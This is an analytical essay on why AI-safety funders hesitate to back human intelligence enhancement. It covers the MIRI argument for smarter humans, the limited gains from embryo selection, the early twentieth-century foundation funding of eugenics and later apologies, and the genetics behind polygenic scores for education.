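# Eugenics, reputation and the reluctance of AI-safety funders to support human intelligence enhancement

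## Why some people worried about AI want smarter humans, and why eugenics comes up

Human intelligence enhancement is any deliberate attempt to raise people's cognitive ability, whether through genes, drugs, devices or software. Some of the people who most fear advanced AI want much more enhancement, because they think humanity may need smarter people to survive once machines are more capable than humans. However, the largest funders of AI-safety work have put little or no money into making people smarter. The usual explanation is that they worry about their reputations, because enhancement, particularly by genetic means, recalls eugenics. Eugenics was the programme of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children, and in the twentieth century it led to forced sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, to mass murder.

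### The argument from AI risk

The argument starts from alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals reliably match what people want. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from a mistaken one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, people eventually discover such mistakes and correct them, but on this view nobody would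 survive a failed superintelligence to do so.

Many AI researchers hope that AI itself will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve what the best humans cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its proposals. They propose making humans smarter instead. They argue that humans already have roughly the right motives, and that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work. They cite Einstein as evidence that such thinking is possible, since he reached general relativity from very few empirical clues. This one case from physics doesn't show that a higher IQ would reliably produce such judgement, only that such judgement is possible.

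They think the AI companies would have to stop before this could work, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades. The two are happy to work towards that halt with people who reject enhancement. They are also unsure whether the biology will work, but are more confident that enhancement "deserves a lot more investment and exploration than it's currently getting".

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, makes a broader case. He spent seven years at MIRI before concluding, as Mother Jones (2026) reported, that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He then founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for developing embryo editing. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, his term for enhancement), he applies the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less smart would reduce the danger from AI, and it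 would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He concedes that this is not a proof, and suggests some ways greater intelligence could help. Humanity may get only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely, and would then have to rely on theory and foresight instead of trial and error. A world with millions of extra geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. AI developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people clearly smarter than they are.

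The obvious objection is that smarter people might build dangerous AI faster. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out this argument at length, though he does not believe every point in it and says that some give him real pause. On this argument, extra brainpower most speeds up work held back by a lack of difficult ideas. Blue-sky AI research is work of that kind, and governments can hardly detect it because it needs little more than ordinary computers. Regulation depends more on legwork and on people having time to absorb the danger, and most of those people are already alive and would gain little from enhancement. Alignment does need ideas, but it may turn them into progress less efficiently. Researchers who want to make AI more capable can split into many teams and test what works, while alignment researchers have to understand each known obstacle before they can search in the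 right place. AI companies also offer money and status. If alignment is already on course to be solved too late, speeding up both kinds of research equally would not change that.

Benson-Tilsen answers that a society which steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a deeper problem, and that fixing it also takes brainpower. This answer seems weak because it assumes the new brainpower would go toward fixing that problem, which is the point in dispute. One commenter on part 2 observed that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them work on AI risk. The commenter's figures were rough (11 million at first, later 7.5 million, both from chatbots), but the observation does not depend on them. The objection would be much weaker if AI development were halted and the halt held, but otherwise it is hard to dismiss.

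### Four routes, and how far embryo selection goes

The genetic route is called reprogenetics, which is technology that lets parents choose or change the genes of their future children. In embryo selection, parents undergoing IVF choose which embryo to implant based on its DNA. Germline editing changes the DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations inherit the change. Most countries prohibit its use for reproduction, but the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited embryos in 2018, and three babies were born from them, according to later reports.

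Drugs are the most familiar route to enhancement. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate can improve wakefulness or attention, but have not produced large gains in reasoning among healthy people. Brain devices stimulate the brain or connect it to a computer, and have so far mainly helped patients with paralysis and other disorders. AI tools help people research, forecast or check an argument without changing the brain itself.

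Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics is the likeliest route to large gains in intelligence (roughly 30 to 50 IQ points), which is why an argument about AI ends up so close to eugenics. This route would also be slow. One contributor to the discussion of his essay guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the techniques within five or ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another guessed that gains of even 20 or 30 points were about fifty years away, reasoning that doctors would first want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood.

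The embryo selection that parents can buy today is much more modest. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and a polygenic score adds up their estimated effects to predict it. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, *Cell*, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the gain from choosing embryos by this score. Karavani and colleagues used real genetic data to simulate the genomes of five embryos per couple, then picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points over the family's average, which is a sixth of the 15-point standard deviation of IQ tests.

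The arithmetic behind the figure is fairly simple. Siblings differ from one another by only about half the genetic variance found in the whole population. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of n embryos gains roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × Eₙ

points, where Eₙ is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. For five draws it is about 1.16, and for ten about 1.54. A score that explains 5% of the variation therefore gives about 2.8 points with five embryos. Doubling the number of embryos adds only a third to that, whereas a more accurate score helps a good deal more.

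The real gain could be smaller. Carmi Lab, the research group behind the *Cell* study, notes in *Questions and answers on our paper* that scores predict less well between siblings than between strangers, and considerably less well in people without European ancestry. Selecting for higher IQ may also slightly raise the risks of anorexia and autism.

Newer estimates are higher, and they conflict. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post whose author discloses conflicts of interest, reports that the company Herasight puts the gain at about six points from five embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, also gives six points, but from ten embryos and with a score that explains 14% of the variation, which its author thinks is the most that the usual kind of genetic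 study could ever achieve. With five embryos, that score would give about 4.6 points by the formula above, while Herasight's figure needs a score that explains nearly a quarter of the variation. In April 2026 the company's researchers defended their predictor in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, arguing that it captures direct genetic effects, though they acknowledge that the interpretation of such scores remains contested.

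Nobody in this dispute claims a gain near 30 points. Jonathan Anomaly, Herasight's communications director, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ in isolation is "borderline nonsense". The large gains Benson-Tilsen has in mind would need techniques still in development, such as making eggs from skin or blood cells and then selecting or editing over several rounds.

### Whether voluntary selection is eugenics

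Francis Galton, a British scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He meant a science of everything that improves "the inborn qualities of a race" (Wilkinson, 2008, *“Eugenics talk” and the language of bioethics*). Most people would accept that eugenics centrally involves trying to improve the human gene pool, but definitions otherwise differ. The movement that took up Galton's idea encouraged some people to have children and stopped others from doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), American county fairs held contests for "fitter families", while states sterilised people whom officials judged feeble-minded or otherwise unfit. The practice did not officially end until the late 1970s.

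Race science, which presented as scientific the claim that racial groups differ innately in intelligence or character, developed alongside eugenics. In *Scientific Racism*, the US National Human Genome Research Institute describes how leading scientists promoted such beliefs in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The institute's page *Eugenics* traces the eugenicists' narrow notion of "fitness" partly to these beliefs. Choosing among one couple's embryos for intelligence requires no belief about racial differences, but it does rely on the claim that genes affect intelligence, and critics remember the race science that earlier scientists built on that claim.

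Several philosophers defend what they call liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits without direction from the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish it from the old eugenics on the grounds that parents decide by their own values, the aim is the good of the child or the family, and the genetics is sounder. Others reserve the word "eugenics" mainly for coercion. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* notes that people today typically use it pejoratively, especially when a state forces or limits choices.

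Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, instead accept the label. They argue that anyone who approves of prenatal testing already approves of some eugenics, so calling a practice eugenics cannot settle whether it is wrong. The logic seems right, but it does not help an organisation whose critics use the word anyway. Veit and colleagues themselves complain that many people treat the label as a substitute for an argument.

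Critics say the absence of force does not settle the matter. If many parents choose under the influence of prejudice against disabled people, their private choices can add up to a social pattern that reflects that prejudice. Rich families could also buy advantages that poor ones cannot. Emily Klancher Merchant, a historian of science quoted in a UC Davis article on embryo screening, calls the technology elite's campaign for more births "a vehicle for eugenic activity" and regards the belief that intelligence is primarily genetic as an illusion. Her suspicion has some basis. Mother Jones reported that in a 2018 paper titled "Defending eugenics", Anomaly worried about "bad effects on the gene pool" if successful, educated women had few children, which is a concern about a population even if the remedy is voluntary.

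The liberal defence does not fully cover the AI-risk argument for enhancement, though one can still think such a project justified. The argument does not involve government coercion, and Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to all. But its aim is to produce people who will solve a problem for humanity, whereas the liberal defence rests largely on the interests of the child and the family. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a collective project when they write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

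### The funders and what they might fear

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures and Tallinn both have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and to the rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong, which began worrying about AI early.

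Supporting enhancement could harm such a funder because others may link it, fairly or not, to something discredited. The most direct harm would be to the funder's own name. Veit and colleagues report that opponents of Anomaly's paper started petitions against it and that activists called for his dismissal. Nobody can dismiss a foundation, but journalists can describe it as a backer of eugenics, and its other grantees may have to answer for the connection.

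A funder could also lose talent and allies. AI safety depends on recruiting researchers and working with universities and campaign groups, and some of the people involved share the objections that disability scholars and historians have raised. They might resign, decline a grant or never apply, and the loss of people who never apply would be hard to measure.

The remaining fear is that legislators might take warnings about AI less seriously if the donors funding those warnings were also paying for attempts to engineer cleverer children. Benson-Tilsen describes a related danger, that a bitter political fight over enhancement could use up the attention and political will needed to restrain AI. That could happen even if nobody thought worse of AI safety for its link to enhancement. In either case, much of the damage would fall on organisations that had no part in the decision to fund enhancement,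 so even a donor that cared nothing for its own reputation could have a reason to hold back.

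## How Carnegie, Rockefeller and other foundations paid for eugenics, and how they later answered for it

Donors who worry about backing enhancement have a real precedent for their concern. In the early twentieth century, money from several of the largest American fortunes paid for eugenics research, and some of the scientists it supported later helped write sterilisation laws in the United States and Germany. Most of these scientists were eminent, and eugenics was then a respectable cause. The best-known institutional apologies date only from 2020 onwards, long after the harm was done.

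### What the American money bought

The central figure was Charles Davenport, a Harvard-trained biologist who directed a laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island. He first persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research organisation endowed by Andrew Carnegie, to pay for a genetics station next door. In 1910, according to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*, he persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman, to give $10,000 for a separate Eugenics Record Office. Harry Laughlin ran the office from its opening until it closed.

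Harriman wrote the first cheque and, according to the staff's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, also worked out the office's policy. The notes are among many of the office's papers that the DNA Learning Center at Cold Spring Harbor (DNALC) has put online. In 1918 she handed the office over to Carnegie with an endowment of $500,000 (over $10 million in today's money), according to the notes. The office's closing accounts imply an endowment of roughly half that, so the larger figure may include land and buildings.

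Those accounts put the gross cost of the office at a little over $1 million across 29 years. The staff subtracted the value of the buildings, the archives and the endowment to get a net cost of $316,472.69, or about $900 a month. They added that very little of this was Carnegie's own money, because the Harriman endowment covered most of the bills. The net figure makes the office look less expensive than it was, since it counts the archives as an asset worth about a quarter of a million dollars. But even the gross cost is small for an organisation with so much influence on American law.

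Sources differ on who else paid. A Philanthropy Daily article on *Control*, Adam Rutherford's history of eugenics, lists the main funders as Carnegie, the Rockefeller Foundation and Harriman's estate. *The science of eugenics and sex life*, a popular book of the period by Hadden, Robinson and Melendy, instead names John D. Rockefeller himself as Harriman's fellow contributor.

The office would have looked respectable to a donor who looked into it. Alexander Graham Bell chaired its board of scientific directors, which also included the pathologist William Welch, the economist Irving Fisher and the geneticist T. H. Morgan, as DNALC's *Eugenics Record Office, board of scientific directors and functions* shows. Much of the plan was dry. The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* describes research into marriages between close relatives and the family histories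 of immigrants, and a fireproof building for the records.

John Harvey Kellogg, the health reformer who ran a famous sanatorium at Battle Creek, Michigan, was a smaller donor. His Race Betterment Foundation held national conferences in 1914, 1915 and 1928, and worked with Davenport's office on a registry of families with supposedly good heredity. It publicised eugenics more than it researched it. The Race Betterment Foundation was separate from the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, still a major American charity, which his brother Will set up in 1930.

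### From family studies to sterilisation

It is unusually easy to trace how the grants led to harm, because the same few people carried out most of the steps. The record office held summer courses to train field workers, who interviewed families and charted which members they judged to be feeble-minded, criminal or insane. *The Jukes in 1915* (Estabrook, 1916), written by one of the office's researchers and published by Carnegie, updated a well-known nineteenth-century study of a poor New York family. Such studies tended to treat poverty and lack of schooling as signs of bad heredity.

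Laughlin turned the research into legislation. Several early state sterilisation laws had failed in court, so in 1922 he published a model law that he hoped would survive a constitutional challenge. Virginia passed a similar statute in 1924 and tested it in court with the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had confined in an institution for the feeble-minded. Laughlin supplied written testimony that her condition was hereditary, although he had never met her. Estabrook testified in person that her infant daughter was below average, although the girl later made her school's honour roll. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one.

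American doctors had performed fewer than 10,000 of these operations before the ruling. The total eventually reached more than 67,000, according to The Edwin Black Show (2021), a programme by the journalist who wrote *War Against the Weak*. The programme is promotional material, but historians usually put the total between 60,000 and 70,000.

The donors were responsible for only part of that total. Indiana passed the first state sterilisation law in 1907, three years before Harriman's first gift. California, which performed about 20,000 of the operations, passed its own in 1909. Some American states would therefore have sterilised people even if the record office had never existed. The office contributed a ready-made statute, expert witnesses and much scientific authority, and the ruling it helped to win greatly reduced the legal risk for other states that wanted to do the same.

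The science behind these laws was poor even on its own assumptions. Suppose that a recessive gene causes some condition, so that people have it only if they inherit a copy from each parent. If the gene's frequency is q, then under random mating a share q² of the population has the condition, while 2q(1 − q) carry a single hidden copy. If nobody with the condition has children, the gene's frequency in the next generation falls only to

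q / (1 + q).

For a recessive condition that affects 1% of people, the frequency of the gene variant (q) is 0.1, and 18% of people are carriers. Sterilising every affected person would reduce the rate from 1% to about 0.83% in one generation. Halving the rate this way would take more than four generations, or about a century.

Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, point out that few eugenicists after about 1920 expected to eliminate any trait, because they understood that people who appear normal carry most harmful genes. (Robert Resta is a retired genetic counsellor and Diane Paul has written several histories of eugenics.) The eugenicists still thought a slow reduction was worth having. Better genetics weakened the case for sterilisation, but its supporters did not drop it.

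### Rockefeller money in Germany

The Rockefeller Foundation came to German eugenics through medicine. In the early 1920s it mainly supported German medical teaching, and around 1925 its officers became interested in research centres, including the psychiatric institute Emil Kraepelin had founded in Munich, now the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry. According to the institute's centenary history, the foundation gave it $325,000 (about $6 million today) for a new building in 1926. An earlier benefactor was James Loeb, a banker of German-Jewish origin who had been Kraepelin's patient. It is hard to believe that Loeb intended to advance racial hygiene, and the Rockefeller grant also looks like support for psychiatry in general.

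Ernst Rüdin, who built up the institute's research on heredity, was teaching in Basel when the foundation made the grant. He returned to Munich in 1928 and became the institute's managing director in 1931. *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"* (Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) describes how he helped the Nazi government prepare its sterilisation law in 1933. German authorities sterilised between 350,000 and 400,000 people under the law. Rüdin's meticulous patient records later made it easier to find victims for sterilisation and murder. According to MPI's history, the institute's neuropathologists obtained hundreds of brain specimens between 1940 and 1944, mostly from victims of the killing programme, and researchers kept using them into the 1960s.

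The foundation could have seen some of this coming in 1926. Rüdin had advocated sterilising "inferior persons" in print from early in his career, and some of the weakness in his science was also visible. If a single recessive gene caused schizophrenia, about a quarter of the children in the families he studied should have developed it. His 1916 study found that only about 5% did, according to *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, a history of heredity research in mental health.

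The more awkward evidence was in a study that Rüdin never published, of 650 families of patients with manic-depressive illness. When both parents were healthy, 7.4% of the children became ill, compared with the 25% expected from a recessive gene. When one parent was affected, the figure was 23.8%, compared with the 50% expected from a dominant gene. Kösters and colleagues think he most likely withheld the study because these figures could not justify the measures he wanted. A careful programme officer could have read all of Rüdin's published work without learning of these results.

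The foundation has less of an excuse for its funding in Berlin, because the purpose of the institute it supported was in the name. According to DNALC's *Kaiser Wilhelm Institute and plaque, still image with detail*, it provided funds in 1927 to build the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics. The institute's director, Eugen Fischer, concentrated on racial genetics and its eugenic uses until 1942. Weiss (2004), in *Humangenetik und Politik als wechselseitige Ressourcen*, argues that the regime and the geneticists used each other and that both benefited from the field's international standing. If she is right, grants from a famous American foundation probably helped by adding to that standing, largely regardless of their size. People now remember the institute mainly for its collaboration with Josef Mengele at Auschwitz.

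The Rockefeller Foundation continued to fund work in Germany after Hitler came to power. In 1930 its trustees had voted money for a physics institute, and its president, Max Mason, had promised Max Planck that the grant would go ahead. After 1933 most of its officers would have preferred to delay, but they were reluctant to go back on a commitment, and the foundation eventually paid. It also helped 300 scholars escape from Nazi Germany, at a cost of $1.5 million by its own account. The physics grant had nothing to do with eugenics, but it shows how hard it can be for a funder to withdraw after making a promise.

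Carnegie knew more than the other foundations, since Davenport was one of its department heads and Laughlin lobbied openly for sterilisation and immigration restriction while working for it. In 1929 Davenport and Fischer drafted a memo urging Mussolini to pursue eugenics with "maximum speed". Carnegie's own researchers were campaigning, so its leaders did not need to foresee how politicians might misuse the research.

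### Why Carnegie closed the record office

Davenport retired in June 1934. The following year a panel convened by Carnegie concluded that its eugenics research lacked scientific merit, as Carnegie's president later acknowledged in *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020). The panel also advised the office to stop campaigning. Carnegie nevertheless kept the office open for another four years. Meanwhile, the University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree for his services to race hygiene, and he helped to found the Pioneer Fund, which later paid for research on race and intelligence. The engineer Vannevar Bush became president of Carnegie in January 1939 and pressed Laughlin to retire. The office changed its name to the Genetics Record Office in July and closed on 31 December.

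The scientific criticism gave Carnegie grounds for closing the office, but the four-year delay suggests that criticism was not enough until somebody in charge was willing to act on it. Reputation also seems to have played a part. Eugenics Archive describes Laughlin as an increasing embarrassment, and dropping the word "eugenics" six months before the office closed looks like an attempt to distance Carnegie from the movement. Saving money was probably not the main reason, if the Harriman endowment did cover most of the costs.

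Eugenics Archive also says that knowledge of Nazi horrors ensured the movement's end in America. This only loosely fits the timing of the record office's closure. The systematic killing of psychiatric patients was just beginning when the office closed, so what Americans already knew of Nazi policy was forced sterilisation and the persecution of Jews. Resta and Paul also doubt that Nazi horrors ended American eugenics more broadly. They note that American sterilisations continued after the war, and that prominent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, kept arguing for some control of human reproduction, in some cases into the 1970s. According to an American Philosophical Society archive guide, the record office's files went to a human genetics institute at the University of Minnesota, which kept them until the institute closed in 1991.

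### The apologies, and who bore the cost

Carnegie apologised on 12 August 2020, more than eighty years after it closed the office. Eric Isaacs, its president, wrote that supporting eugenics had made the institution complicit in "decades of brutal and unconscionable actions" by governments. He admitted that it had previously tried to deal with the matter by distancing itself. He promised to make the institution more diverse, but did not mention compensation. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the separate grant-making foundation that had helped to fund the institution, said that the work it funded had "regrettably" included eugenics research. The Hudson Institute commentary *Carnegie’s Midnight Confession* complained that Isaacs had understated the connection by saying that Davenport "received Carnegie support", when he had run a Carnegie department.

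More statements followed in September 2021, around a conference marking the centenary of the Second International Eugenics Congress. The American Museum of Natural History, which had hosted the congress, apologised in its *Museum Statement on Eugenics* (2021). Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, said that he and his colleagues "deeply regret" the foundation's involvement in eugenics (Beasley, 2021, *Top global foundations mount effort to confront legacies of eugenics*). Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, said that an investigation into its history was under way, but did not apologise. The foundation does not appear to have published any findings.

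The American Society of Human Genetics apologised on 24 January 2023 for the part some of its founders and past presidents had played in eugenics, and for its silence when others misused genetics. In *ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research* (2023), it promised to publish a 27-page history and to stop naming its awards after individuals while it checked their records. Resta and Paul welcomed the apology but asked why it had taken so long, when historians had documented the society's role more than thirty years earlier.

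The timing probably has more to do with American politics than with anything historians discovered. The society says its board commissioned the review after the racial and social unrest of 2020, and Isaacs apologised that summer. A well-documented association with eugenics can apparently last for decades before it harms an organisation, which makes the harm very hard to forecast.

There is little sign that the association hurt the foundations' other work in the meantime. Carnegie's genetics department at Cold Spring Harbor, which had housed the record office, later employed Barbara McClintock and Alfred Hershey, both of whom won Nobel Prizes. The Rockefeller Foundation put $11.5 million into psychiatry in ten years, including $1.28 million for McGill University in 1932, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Building Understanding of Mental Health*. That account, first published in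 2013, names beneficiaries in Montreal, Chicago and London but not the institute in Munich. The foundations' other work clearly did not collapse, though universities may have turned down grants or scientists may have stayed away for reasons nobody recorded.

Even the scientists most closely involved kept much of their standing at first. Otmar von Verschuer, who had directed the Berlin institute during its collaboration with Mengele, sought a university chair in Frankfurt after the war. Weiss found 21 letters about him from scientists outside Germany, and the overwhelming majority supported his appointment. The Rockefeller Foundation refused to fund German science at the pre-war level, but the records of its deliberations do not mention the crimes of the scientists it had supported.

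Others suffered more of the consequences than the foundations did. Weiss writes that the Berlin researchers did lasting damage to the reputation of human genetics, and she cites James Watson's view that German geneticists would have had an easier time if somebody had bulldozed the institute straight after the war. The American Society of Human Genetics has had to answer for the eugenics movement, although it was founded in 1948, after the movement's main research office had closed. At Pathfinder International, a reproductive health charity, two board members descended from its founder, Clarence Gamble, resigned in 2021 partly over how to address his ties to eugenics. These are examples of spillover, in which organisations suffer for what others did, or for what their predecessors did long ago.

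For an AI-risk funder, this is both reassuring and worrying. Carnegie and Rockefeller could withstand the embarrassment because they were rich, old and involved in many fields. AI safety is much smaller and depends more on goodwill, so the groups such a funder supports may be closer to the position of the German geneticists. The long delay is also a poor guide to what would happen now, because eugenics was respectable when Harriman gave her money and a donor who funds genetic enhancement today would face an existing stigma. Some philanthropists also pay to keep the history in view. The Mellon Foundation gave $751,000 to the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of heritable gene editing, for a project on past and present eugenic abuses.

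### Whether voluntary enhancement is a fair comparison

Defenders of enhancement reply that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive and based on bad science, and that a couple choosing among their own embryos involves neither. Much of this seems right ethically. The worst harms of eugenics depended on state power, and embryo selection for intelligence doesn't require a law like Virginia's.

The fact that the science was bad is less reassuring than it sounds. A donor in 1910 could not have avoided the mistake by consulting leading scientists, because leading scientists sat on the record office's board. Polygenic scores rest on far better data than Laughlin's pedigrees did, but eugenicists in the 1920s also had better genetics than their predecessors, and they mostly responded by expecting slower results.

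Eugenics always had a voluntary side, and some of it closely resembled intelligence enhancement. Resta and Paul describe H. J. Muller, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who led the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948. In *Out of the Night* (1935), he proposed raising the level of the whole population by inseminating women on a mass scale with the sperm of men of superior intellect and character. He tried and failed to interest Stalin in the idea. In the 1960s he revived it as "germinal choice", a name meant to emphasise that it was voluntary. Muller sincerely supported voluntary choice but still accepted force for people he considered unfit. In a 1932 paper, he attacked the race and class prejudices of other eugenicists while also calling the sterilisation of "imbeciles" unquestionable.

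Resta and Paul take no side on whether "eugenics" includes voluntary schemes, but they observe that if it does, eugenics never really ended. Until the 1980s, for example, most studies of genetic counselling judged its success partly by whether fewer disabled children were born or by what clients decided about having children. Under this broader definition, a programme can be eugenic because of what its organisers hope to achieve, even if every participant is free to refuse, and the AI-risk case for enhancement could well qualify.

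A version of Muller's idea was eventually tried. The businessman Robert Graham's Repository for Germinal Choice, a California sperm bank that sought Nobel laureates as donors, became public in 1980, and about 200 children were born through it before it closed in 1999. Unlike the sterilization upheld in Buck v. Bell, it involved no coercion. However, the only laureate who publicly identified himself as a donor was the physicist William Shockley, already notorious for claiming that black people were innately less intelligent. The press connected the project with race science almost immediately, rather than eighty years later as with the record office. For a funder worried mainly about its reputation, the sperm bank is probably the closer precedent.

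## The backlash against genetic research on intelligence and education

Shockley's involvement harmed the sperm bank so quickly because Americans had already been arguing about race and IQ for more than a decade. Most geneticists who study intelligence or education have no interest in comparing races, but the dispute still affects which data they can obtain, where they can publish and how they describe their results. Genetic enhancement depends on their work, because selecting embryos for intelligence requires studies that link genetic variants to it.

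### Jensen, *The Bell Curve* and the Pioneer Fund

In 1969 Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, published an article in the *Harvard Educational Review* called "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" He argued that neither could be boosted very much. He attributed about 80% of the variation in IQ to genes, and thought it a reasonable hypothesis that genes also contributed to the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans. Students demonstrated against him, and for a time he needed police protection.

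The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied the following year with an example that teachers still use. Suppose a farmer takes two handfuls of seed from one mixed bag and sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. Plants in the same plot share the same soil, so differences in height within each plot are genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil. Likewise, genes could explain most of the variation in IQ within each group and none of the gap between them. The example shows that Jensen's inference fails, though not that his conclusion was false.

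The argument flared up again in 1994, when the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. Most of the book is about class. They argued that intelligence increasingly decides who gets ahead in America, and that it is partly inherited. But they also thought it highly likely that genes contributed something to racial gaps in IQ, and this claim dominated the public discussion. The American Psychological Association set up a task force, which reported in 1996 that IQ tests predict school performance fairly well and that genes matter substantially to individual differences. It also concluded that nobody could adequately explain the IQ gap between Black and white Americans, and that there was little direct evidence for a genetic explanation.

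The Pioneer Fund, which Laughlin helped found in 1937, paid for much of the hereditarian research. Its money came from Wickliffe Draper, an industrialist whom the historian Emily Merchant, speaking to UC Davis, called a Nazi sympathiser. The fund gave Jensen over $1 million, and it supported J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, who both claimed that races differ innately in intelligence and later ran the fund. Herrnstein and Murray cited several of its grantees. Shockley, another beneficiary, wanted the government to pay people to be sterilised, and to pay more to those with lower IQs.

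This probably made the stigma self-reinforcing. As respectable donors avoided the subject, a larger share of the remaining money came from a fund with past Nazi sympathies, which gave respectable donors a better reason to stay away. Merchant adds that the field's links to eugenics extend beyond the extremists. Many early behaviour geneticists belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and she thinks today's researchers seem unaware of this history.

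### How a polygenic score for education works

Jensen and his critics had to argue from twins, adopted children and average test scores. Modern researchers instead begin with a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They collect DNA from a very large number of people and record, at millions of places in the genome, whether each person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. They then test, one variant at a time, whether people with more copies have more years of schooling, after adjusting for sex, year of birth and broad patterns of ancestry. With so many tests, chance alone would produce thousands of apparent links, so researchers count a result only if the odds of getting it by chance are below 5 in 100 million. That is the usual 1-in-20 standard divided by about a million independent tests.

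The polygenic score adds the results together:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where each x is the number of copies a person carries and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. In practice researchers also adjust the estimates for neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together, and they include many variants that fall short of the strict threshold.

Researchers interested in intelligence study years of schooling mostly for practical reasons. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* explains that testing the intelligence of hundreds of thousands of people is difficult, whereas most health surveys already ask about education. One of the largest genetic studies of intelligence itself had about 270,000 participants, and its polygenic score explained about 5% of the variation in adult intelligence.

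The education studies are much larger. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the scores from all four the same way, so the figures are comparable.

| Year | People in the study | Variants identified | Variation in schooling explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
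| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

The exact share depends on the people tested and the method. The main version of the 2022 score explained 12–16%, up from 11–13% for the 2018 score. A version that Okbay and colleagues built with different software explained 13–17%. Nearly tripling the sample added only a few percentage points. An extra copy of a typical variant is associated with only about 1.4 more weeks of schooling.

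Whether 13% is a lot depends on how the score is used. In one group of young Americans, 71% of those in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 7% of those in the bottom tenth. But people with the same score still vary widely in their schooling. If a score explains 13.3% of the variation, knowing it narrows the likely range of somebody's schooling by only about 7% (√(1 − 0.133) ≈ 0.93). Okbay and colleagues say that the score cannot meaningfully predict one person's education.

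### Why prediction falls within families and across ancestries

A genetic variant can be correlated with longer schooling without causing it. A mother's genes may have helped her stay in education, and her education may help her child even if the child did not inherit those genes. People whose ancestors came from one region may also have gone to better schools. The resemblance between partners adds to the problem. Okbay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.175 between partners' polygenic scores, whereas matching on education alone would have produced about 0.03.

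Researchers can separate out much of this by comparing siblings, since chance decides which of a parent's two copies each child inherits. If β is a variant's effect in the whole population, it is roughly the sum

β = δ + α

where δ is the direct effect on the person who carries the variant and α is everything else. In about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with genotyped parents, Okbay and colleagues found that the direct effect of the education score was 0.556 times its population effect. The share of variation explained goes with the square of the effect, so direct effects account for only 31% of the score's predictive power. On the 13.3% average, that leaves about 4%.

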